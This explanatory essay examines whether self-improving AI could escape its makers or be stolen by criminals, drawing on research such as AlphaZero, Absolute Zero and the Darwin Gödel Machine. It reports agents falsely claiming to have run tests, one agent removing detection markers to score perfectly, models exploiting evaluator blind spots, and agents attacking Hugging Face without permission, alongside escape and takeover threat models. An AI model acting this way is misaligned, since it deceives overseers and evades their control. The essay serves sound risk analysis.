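# Self-improving algorithms and the fear that criminals could get hold of them

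## The fear and the claims it rests on

A self-learning algorithm is a program that gets better at a task using data or experience it gathers or generates, without a person supplying the right answers. Such programs have played board games for decades and alarm almost nobody. The fear is that a more capable AI system, one that learns to improve itself without human direction, could escape the control of the people responsible for it and end up with criminals, who would then have a tool that grows more powerful the longer they keep it.

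That worry bundles several claims together, and some of them could be true while others are false. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. A program can improve itself without human direction.
2. It can leave its makers' oversight, so that they can no longer see, correct or stop what it does.
3. Criminals can obtain it.
4. They can run it and keep it improving.
5. Nobody could contain the harm.

If all five premises hold, criminals could obtain a program that keeps getting more dangerous and that nobody can stop. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 95% each, the figure is about 77%. If a premise is false, a smaller worry may remain. For example, thieves who can run a stolen program but can't improve it still have a useful tool for fraud or hacking.

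Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as self-improvement. The strong form is usually called recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves the means of improving itself or its successor, so that gains lead to further gains. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the leading companies disagree on what qualifies. Some include any contribution by AI to building the next model, while others include only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so premise 1 is already true on the broad definition. On the strict definition, Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026) judged in September 2026 that the milestone had not yet been reached, although AI was by then leading about 26%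 of research and development work at the AI company Anthropic.

The harm in premise 5 covers just as wide a range. It could be a wave of fraud that the police never bring under control. At the extreme, it could come from what *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls catastrophic capabilities, which are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

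### What would have to spread

An algorithm is a list of instructions for getting something done, such as the steps of long division. Modern AI systems use algorithms, but most of their capability comes from other sources. The word can therefore mislead, because it suggests a piece of mathematics, perhaps short enough for a thief to carry away on a slip of paper.

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers it has learned, called weights. The junk-mail filter in an email account is a small model. Training sets the weights. The filter guesses whether a message is junk, the user's click shows whether the guess was right, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. In a simple filter, one weight might record how strongly the word "prize" counts towards junk. Large models have far more weights, and hardly any of them has such a clear meaning.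 In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained that people can inspect what goes into such a network and what comes out, but nobody understands what happens in between.

Compute is the computing power needed to train, test or run a model. A phone that gets hot and slow while editing a video is short of compute. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. If asked to arrange a weekend away, it might search for trains, compare hotels and fill in the booking forms. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A student can put a small one on a laptop and keep using it offline, even if the publisher later withdraws it.

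The slip-of-paper picture does fit an older kind of program. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The code was small, ran on ordinary university machines, and did not learn. Azhar (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that it infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

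A leading AI model is much harder to spread. Its training algorithm may well be public, but turning that algorithm into a model takes data and an enormous amount of compute. To avoid training one, a criminal would need a copy of the weights, which are a very large file, and machines that can run the model. Premise 4 also requires spare compute for experiments and the surrounding software that proposes changes to the system, tests them and keeps the good ones. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, Google expects any speed-up of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who takes only the weights would therefore lack part of what self-improvement requires.

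How much compute a self-improving system would need is an open question, and even people who take premise 4 seriously allow for a wide range. Clymer and colleagues define a danger threshold at which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using "little compute" and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They count as "little" anything up to 100 times the compute that the most advanced developers use for training, so a system could meet the definition and still need far more compute than any gang could obtain. They also acknowledge that nobody may ever reach the threshold.

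However, the mathematical picture understates the danger in one respect. Engineers can't easily find and remove the harmful part of a model's weights, as they could with a line in a formula or a short program. Google says weights need guarding because anyone who can modify them may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model and use all of its capabilities.

### Getting loose and getting taken

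Popular accounts tend to blend two events. In the "loose" version, the program escapes by itself. In the "stolen" version, people obtain it, whether through burglary, a leak, deliberate publication or rental. Clymer and colleagues make much the same distinction between what they call self-proliferation and theft. In the first case, AI agents copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and continue to improve, perhaps becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years. In the second, hackers steal the software and use it to build stronger systems without needing to recruit a team of talented researchers.

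The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) draws a similar distinction in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, between people who use AI to break into systems and AIs that break into systems on their own, "not even maliciously". He considers both important and the second potentially more destabilising.

The two versions depend on different premises. The loose version needs premises 1, 2 and 5, and criminals hardly matter to it. In the stolen version, premise 2 is almost automatically true, because theft ends the makers' oversight of that copy however well the program behaves. That version depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Even a perfectly obedient model can be worth stealing, and excellent security against thieves may not stop a model from escaping on its own.

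Evidence for one version is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack bears directly on premise 2 but provides little evidence about premise 3, because no criminal obtained the agents. It also did not establish everything that the loose version requires. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack to distinguish four things that people lump together as "rogue AI". Two of them, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a restricted environment, have happened. The other two, a full escape and infiltration by an insider, were still hypothetical in October 2026, though Sourbut thought they might be close.

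One version can also lead to the other. A program that copies itself onto hijacked servers leaves its weights there, and a criminal who controls one of those servers could take them without having to steal from the original maker. Thieves could also lose control of a system they stole. Google notes that once someone copies a highly capable model out of a company, somebody is more likely to deploy it "without adequate control and oversight". A criminal group would probably have less skill at supervising such a system than the company it robbed, and less reason to try. Premise 1 makes either sequence worse than an ordinary leak because, as Clymer and colleagues observe, a leaked system of this kind can keep becoming more capable.

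### How people have worded the fear

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the oldest well-known statement of the idea, does not mention criminals. In it, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers usually cut this condition, along with the paper's first sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Read together, the two passages make Good look like an advocate of building the machine who attached a condition. The condition is an odd safeguard, because it relies on the machine itself to tell people how to control it. The paper asserts premise 1 and treats premise 2 as a real possibility.

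Barrat's later statements deal more directly with the spread of the technology. A British edition of *Our Final Invention* appeared in 2023 with a new preface, which opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, resigning from Google. It ends with open fright at companies' release of language-model systems that Barrat regards as self-improving. Speaking to The Bookseller (2023), Barrat accused a few technology companies of "disseminating AI that will soon be able to improve its own intelligence" while nobody had a strategy for living with the result. This statement asserts premise 1 as a near prospect and comes close to premise 5. It also shows how premise 3 could come true, because criminals can download what companies publish, but Barrat blames the companies.

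Press accounts in the autumn of 2026 mostly gave the loose version of the fear. Scribner described it as "AI learning to make itself unstoppable", then discussed self-copying systems that compete for compute and money. This account relies on premises 1 and 2 and touches on premise 5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported a starker claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might seize computers across the internet. This claim combines premises 2 and 5, and again doesn't require a criminal. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that security experts doubted such a takeover was feasible.

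Some articles present both versions of the fear without connecting them. The headline of Lee (2026), *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, is about programs out of control, but the summary below it is largely about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Most of those dangers involve people using AI, and hardly any depend on a program that improves itself. A reader could easily conclude that one piece of evidence supports all of these claims. Other writers chose between the two versions. Franzen (2026), for example, argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the greater danger lies in some humans using AI to hurt others.

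In a much-noticed sentence of its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". Europol offers no mechanism for this and does not mention self-improvement. Nor does it assert premise 3 there, since it describes a program doing the criminals' job rather than criminals obtaining the program. The surrounding text covers what criminals were already doing with ordinary AI tools, such as writing fraudulent messages in many languages, cloning voices and automating phishing. Corder's (2025) account of the launch, *Europol warns AI is making organized crime ‘more precise and devastating’*, suggests that these uses also stood out there.

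The fullest statement of the argument comes from Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. When it revised its safety framework in February 2025, it warned of the "uncontrolled proliferation" of the ability to speed up or automate AI development (Google DeepMind, 2025). That year's framework, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, described the risk as misuse of models with this ability, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". The first concern was therefore the spread of skill at AI research, from which other dangerous skills might follow.

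The April 2026 version goes further. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it merges the treatment of AI research ability with that of misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. At the highest level it covers, a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google writes that unrestricted access to such a model could let "an actor (or AI systems)" reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time. The words in parentheses extend the warning from a stolen model to one that escapes human control, and Google recommends exceptional security against both.

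Google states all five premises, but each one conditionally. Its "threat actors" need not be criminals, and premise 4 applies only if they have "adequate computational resources". On premise 5, the company says the outcome could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence against rapidly improving systems controlled by such actors. It leaves open whether such a defence exists.

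## What it means for an algorithm to teach itself

The fear assumes, first, that a program can improve itself without human direction. In everyday usage, a program does not have to do much to count as self-learning. TU Delft's *Should we be afraid of self-learning algorithms?*, in which two researchers at the Dutch university give differing answers, applies the term to software that ranks search results, picks posts for a Facebook feed and estimates for American courts how likely an offender is to reoffend. "There's always a human strategy behind using algorithms," says one of the two, Virginia Dignum, who compares such programs to hammers, which are dangerous only in the hands of people who mean harm.

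How much of that strategy stays in human hands varies a great deal from one system to the next. One way to measure it is to ask who supplies each of the following:

- the goal, meaning what counts as getting better
- the data that the program learns from
- the tasks that it practises on
- the evaluator, which judges whether an attempt or a change is any good
- the decision to keep a change
- the decision to stop

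When a program learns without being given the right answers, people may still choose the goal, write the evaluator and switch the machine off at the end. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), uses a slightly stricter definition of self-improvement. Once the process is running, it must not need continuing human labelling or correction, and each round must build on the results of earlier ones. The system may still get help from separate verifiers or teacher models. Under this definition, a system can improve itself autonomously even if people designed every part of it.

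### Three dimensions and an update rule

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe self-improving systems along three dimensions. Persistence is how long the effects of a change last. A chatbot that corrects a mistake in its draft and keeps no record of it has almost no persistence, while a change to a model's weights affects everything the model does afterwards. Mutable scope is what the system can change, which might be only its current answer or might include its stored notes, its tools, its weights, its evaluator or the procedure that produces the changes. Loop closure is how much of the cycle the system completes without outside intervention, from generating tasks and getting feedback to choosing and making a change.

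A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, and none of the three dimensions measures intelligence. Gong and colleagues use these dimensions to distinguish three forms of improvement. Local improvement revises behaviour within one episode and keeps none of the changes afterwards. Persistent system adaptation carries changes into later use. Recursive development changes the procedures that will generate, judge or accept future changes. Only recursive development matches the strong form of premise 1, and many current systems adapt persistently without developing recursively.

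The same paper writes one round of improvement as an update rule. In slightly simplified notation, it has three steps:

1. Dₜ = Propose(Uₜ, Sₜ, Xₜ)
2. Δₜ = Select(Jₜ, Dₜ)
3. Sₜ₊₁ = Apply(Sₜ, Δₜ)

Here t is the round number and S is the system's state, which covers its hardware, weights and stored items such as memories and tools. In step 1, the updater, U, uses the current state and some experience, X, to produce a set of candidate changes, D. In step 2, the evaluator, J, guides the choice of one change, Δ. Step 3 applies that change to produce the new state, from which the next round starts.

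The rule does not guarantee that the new state is better than the old one, because the result depends on the candidates and how well the evaluator judges them. For the improvement to be recursive, the system would also have to change U or J. As long as both stay fixed, its way of improving stays the same.

### A spam filter and a chess player

The junk-mail filter described earlier learned from its user's clicks. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, has a mode that learns without them. It scores each incoming message using fixed rules. By default, it adds messages that score above 12 to its training data as spam and those that score below 0.1 as legitimate mail, and it learns nothing from the rest. To be added as spam, a message must also get at least three points from its header and three from its body.

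In terms of the update rule, the incoming mail is the experience, the scoring rules and thresholds are the evaluator, and the new state is a revised set of statistics about spam. To keep the filter from training on its own output, the designers excluded the learning component's result from the score that decides what the filter learns from. A spammer can still mislead the filter with a message that scores below 0.1, because the filter then learns that such messages are legitimate.

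AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is the best-known case of a system that generates its own experience. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, with the rules of the game but no human games to study. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, a search procedure uses the network to explore 800 simulated continuations. The program plays both sides until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss under the rules.

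After that, training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows with the gap between the actual result, z, and the predicted result, v. The second grows as the network's move probabilities, p, get further from those the search produced, π. The third discourages very large weights, θ. Much of the improvement comes from the second term. The search looks ahead, so its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. Training moves the guess towards that choice, and the next search then starts from a better guess.

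In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 90 games out of 100 against the reigning computer champion and lost eight. The training took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the training games and another 64 to train the network. Over the full nine hours of chess training, the program played 44 million games against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. However, DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game.

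People supplied more than the phrase "self-play" suggests. They gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, designed how it represents the board and the moves, set a maximum game length and fixed the number of training steps in advance. They also had it keep every update, whereas an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, replaced the old version only if the new one won by a margin of 55% in test games. No person or program approved AlphaZero's individual changes, and the game results were enough to keep the learning on course.

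### A model that sets its own problems

An algorithm learning a board game always has problems to practice on, because it has to choose a move in every position. People usually collect the problems used to train a language model. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes that step with a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both writes the problems and solves them.

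The model first writes a short program and an input for it. Ordinary Python software then runs the program and records the output. These make three kinds of puzzle, in which the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The Python software then checks the model's answer. The process started from a single trivial program that returns whatever it receives.

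The model also gets a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves one time in four therefore earns 0.75, and one it solves three times in four earns 0.25. This steers the model towards problems at the edge of its ability.

The main experiment used a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training raised its average score on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. On mathematics tests, which the training did not cover, its average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its combined score of 50.4% beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. However, it led by only 0.3 points in coding, and the best comparable model trained on mathematics problems scored well above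 it in mathematics, at 45.8%. Larger models gained more from the method, while the smallest seemed to stop improving on the puzzles themselves after about 200 training steps.

The "zero" in the name refers to the problems and answers used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge body of text and code, without which it could not have written a program. The researchers chose the three kinds of puzzle and the rewards. They barred programs that use certain sensitive software packages, and also those whose output varies from run to run, because these are hard to check. Another test suggests that choosing better problems was not the main source of the gain. In a version based on the general-purpose Qwen model, full training raised the combined score from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the researchers trained the model only to solve problems, not to set them, the score still rose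 to 45.4%, about four-fifths of the full improvement.

A version built on Meta's Llama model alarmed the researchers by writing, while reasoning, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single sentence is weak evidence that the model had any such aim. However, the Python check covered only final answers, so training would not have penalized the sentence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight, and acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage such a system safely.

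### Learning rules found by machine

People wrote the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into new weights, for both AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The usual rule is backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Some researchers have tried to get machines to find the learning rule as well. This comes closer to the strong form of premise 1, because the learning rule is part of the updater.

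Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, replaced each weight in a neural network with a tiny network that has its own memory. The tiny networks all share about 2,400 numbers, which make up the learning rule. The system stores what it learns about a particular task in about 257,200 other values. An outer process inspired by evolution varied the shared numbers and favoured the versions that led to fewer mistakes over 500 images of handwritten digits.

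The researchers then froze the rule and gave it pictures of clothing, which they had not used during the search. It learned to sort them, improving faster at first than a standard method but ending with slightly worse performance. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call the work a proof of concept. They tried only small problems, and their method needed more computation than backpropagation.

Publicity for the work was bolder. KAUST's *A machine that learns to learn*, an article from the Saudi university where Schmidhuber directs AI research, calls the result "a general self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) model". In it, Schmidhuber asks whether such methods could lead to self-improving AI limited only by computability and physics. The experiment was far more limited, because people designed the outer search and it never changed. The search produced a better learning rule, but that rule was not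 used to find the next one, so the improvement ended when the search did.

Other groups worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that kept a population of about 300 candidate algorithms and found good ones after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days of training. To save compute, the researchers seeded the population with human-designed algorithms. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) wrote that it was still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts.

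Five years later, a group with several of the same members published a much stronger result in the journal Nature. *disco rl*, the group's own summary of the work (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a learning rule called DiscoRL, a neural network that starts out random. A large population of agents, each in its own game, all learned with this rule. The researchers' system measured how well the agents did, calculated how to alter the rule so they would do better, and repeated the process.

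A rule discovered on 57 Atari video games also worked on two other collections of games the team had not used to discover it. When the team added those collections to the search, the resulting rule performed well on three further games. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods, and it improved as the team added more varied games. People chose the games whose scores defined success, wrote the procedure that adjusted the rule, and decided when discovery was complete. The team published its code and the finished rule, so anyone can use them to train new agents.

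The table places these systems on the three dimensions.

| System | Persistence | Mutable scope | Loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Affects how it sorts later mail | Its statistics about spam | Selects and learns from mail unaided, using fixed rules |
| AlphaZero | Affects all later games | The weights of one network | Plays, scores and learns from its own games |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Affects all later rounds | The model's weights and its store of problems | Sets, solves and checks its own problems |
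| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's rule | The rule lasts, but each new learner starts afresh | The learning rule, until the search ends | Searches unaided, on images that people chose |
| DiscoRL | The rule lasts, but each new agent starts afresh | The learning rule, until discovery ends | Searches unaided, in games that people chose |

### Why the evaluator sets the limit

In all of these systems, some reliable signal from outside the learner separates good attempts from bad ones, and the quality of the training data depends on how accurate that signal is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right, and then trains on the answers an evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts all 40 right answers and 10% of the 60 wrong ones, the training set contains 46 answers, and 87% of them are right. If it accepts half the wrong answers, the set contains 70, and only 57% are right. If it accepts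 everything, the figure stays at 40%, and the model learns nothing about which of its answers to imitate.

More generally, let p be the share of questions the model gets right, a the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of right answers in the training set is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is larger than p whenever a is larger than b. An evaluator can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable evaluators, finds the same threshold using a − b, which is 0.9 for the example's stricter evaluator and 0.5 for its more lenient one. When a − b is above zero, the model improves, and the evaluator's errors mainly slow it down. At zero the model makes no progress, and below zero wrong answers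 come to dominate.

Progress also makes the next round easier. If the model gets 60 out of 100 answers right, the same two evaluators produce training sets that are 94% and 75% right. A mediocre evaluator might therefore seem good enough if the model trains for many rounds.

That conclusion holds only if the evaluator's mistakes are roughly random. Suppose the stricter evaluator accepted six wrong answers because each ended by confidently stating that the working had been checked. Training on those answers teaches the model to add the statement. If it later does so in 40 of its 60 wrong answers, the evaluator accepts those 40 along with 40 right ones, and the share of right answers in the training set falls from 87% to 50%. The evaluator hasn't changed, but its measured error rate of 10% is no longer a good guide to how many wrong answers it will accept.

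*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this problem, concludes that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, while errors that the model can exploit make it stall or collapse. The evidence is strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere. Letting the evaluator learn as well may not help. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using answers that the evaluator has already approved, each round may reinforce the same blind spots. SpamAssassin guards against a simple version of this problem by not counting its own learned verdicts.

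Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the answers the model gives it, so if the model never solves a question, there is no right answer to choose. For the same reason, the Absolute Zero Reasoner gets no reward for setting a problem that it cannot solve at all. This kind of self-teaching works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

Mathematics and code suit self-teaching algorithms because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in about a minute, however long it took to solve. A computer can likewise run a program or check each step of a formal proof millions of times using little computing power, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. Business strategies and legal advice have no such test. The outcome may take years to appear and may depend on luck, human judges are slow and expensive, and a model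 acting as judge may have weaknesses that the learning algorithm can exploit.

But code is not always easy to check. Running a program shows exactly what it outputs, which is all the Absolute Zero Reasoner needs. It is harder to tell whether a large piece of software does what its users want. *Rate or Fate?* points out that tests cover only some of the cases a program may have to handle, and that in difficult areas they are sparse and increasingly written by models. A sorting program that works only on lists of up to three items will pass every test if no test uses a longer list.

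An attempt to break into a computer often has a clear result, since a password either works or it doesn't, and attackers can practise on their own machines. Fraud is harder to practise alone because the real test is whether a victim pays, and each attempt takes time and risks attracting attention.

### How much human direction remains

People helped direct every one of these systems. They chose the goal, chose or built the evaluator, and either decided when training would end or could switch the system off. Yang and colleagues describe, as a vision for future research, a language model that people would only need to start.

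Algorithms have taught themselves for years, if that means only that nobody has to step in while the training loop is running. AlphaZero played its 44 million training games of chess without a person judging the moves, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner also wrote its own exercises. This weaker meaning matters to the fear of escape or theft because the direction that people gave these systems is mostly written into software, such as the rules of chess or a program that runs Python. Anyone who copied the whole system would get that software too, and with enough compute, the copy could keep improving without its makers' help. It would improve only at what its evaluator measures, unless the new owner supplied a different evaluator.

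## When a system improves its own ability to improve

AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner became better at their tasks without becoming better at learning. In the strong form of premise 1, the way of learning improves as well, so each gain makes the next one easier to find. The classic argument that such a process would run away comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper, and it goes roughly like this:

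1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design machines that are better still, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

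Once people have a machine that meets Good's definition, steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny. Step 4 is easier to doubt, because "better" may mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms. An explosion may not follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if part of the process can't keep up with the rest.

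They also distinguish several things that people call recursive self-improvement. A feedback loop exists when a technology helps to produce its next version, which is arguably true of most technologies. AI research is automatable once AI working on its own can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, is growth so fast that capability would reach infinity in a finite time. AI research could therefore have a feedback loop, or even become fully automated, without a self-sustaining acceleration.

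The idea covers two different arrangements, although Good wrote as if one machine did the designing. In the first, a program can edit its own code and run the new version. In the second, a company can give AI a growing share of the work of building its next model, while people, data centres and other software do the rest. This matters for the fear of theft because a criminal could copy the program onto a drive, but not the company's staff and data centres.

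### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. One part of the program works on its current task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's code, the available information about its surroundings, and its goal, which is a number to maximise. The program rewrites its code when it finds a proof that a particular change will lead to a higher number than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

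The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. In terms of the update rule given earlier, the updater and the evaluator are both part of the state that the program can modify. Each rewrite has to be better than continuing the search, so the program should not accept a small gain that would rule out a larger one later. All this depends on the axioms being true.

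The demand for proof also makes the design impractical. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine would have to reject some real improvements. In practice, nobody knows how to prove even that a change to a large neural network will make it better at, say, repairing software.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their program is a coding agent made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model studies logs of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent makes by editing its own code. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds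 it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping weaker versions matters because some turn out to be ancestors of the best ones.

After 80 rounds, the program solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in public software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started producing several solutions and choosing among them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

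This is recursive in the sense that an agent that edits code better can also edit itself better. However, only the software around the language model improved. The model's weights never changed, and people wrote the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents. The scores also somewhat overstate what such agents can do. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short findings from an independent AI evaluator, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent ag agents' repairs that passed the SWE-bench tests.

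The evaluator had weaknesses here too. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. When the researchers had the system try to reduce these false claims, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar cycle to problems set by its users. A user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns a score. Two versions of Google's Gemini model then suggest edits, a fast one that produces many suggestions and a stronger one that produces better ones. The system runs every edited program and keeps promising ones to edit further.

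AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method, based on work from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers on average 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

AlphaEvolve made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Because Gemini suggests AlphaEvolve's edits, this is a small example of recursive self-improvement. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%, and Novikov and colleagues say each round of the feedback loop takes months.

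### AI's share of the work at a laboratory

By 2026 the more important evidence came from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition of recursive self-improvement and acknowledges that nobody has achieved it. OpenAI has used the term more freely. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company wrote of seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems.

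In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines, not their quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

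Such estimates warrant caution. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought the tools had sped them up. METR (2026) considers it likely that developers gained more from AI by early 2026, but its newer data are only weak evidence of how much, partly because cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part.

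Anthropic also reports measured results. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and the result doesn't mean that a full-size model could be trained 52 times as fast.

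In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open research problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method also did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-size models.

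In September Anthropic published a broader measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the figure, mentioned earlier, that AI was leading about 26% of the company's research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. In August it was at least a full collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

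The share of tasks led by AI rose sharply, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that share doesn't measure how fast the work is progressing. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and have little effect on how soon the next model arrives, if other tasks were causing the delays. The ratings also come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure.

### How much faster the models improved

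METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or to 3 times.

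Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of the total progress. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

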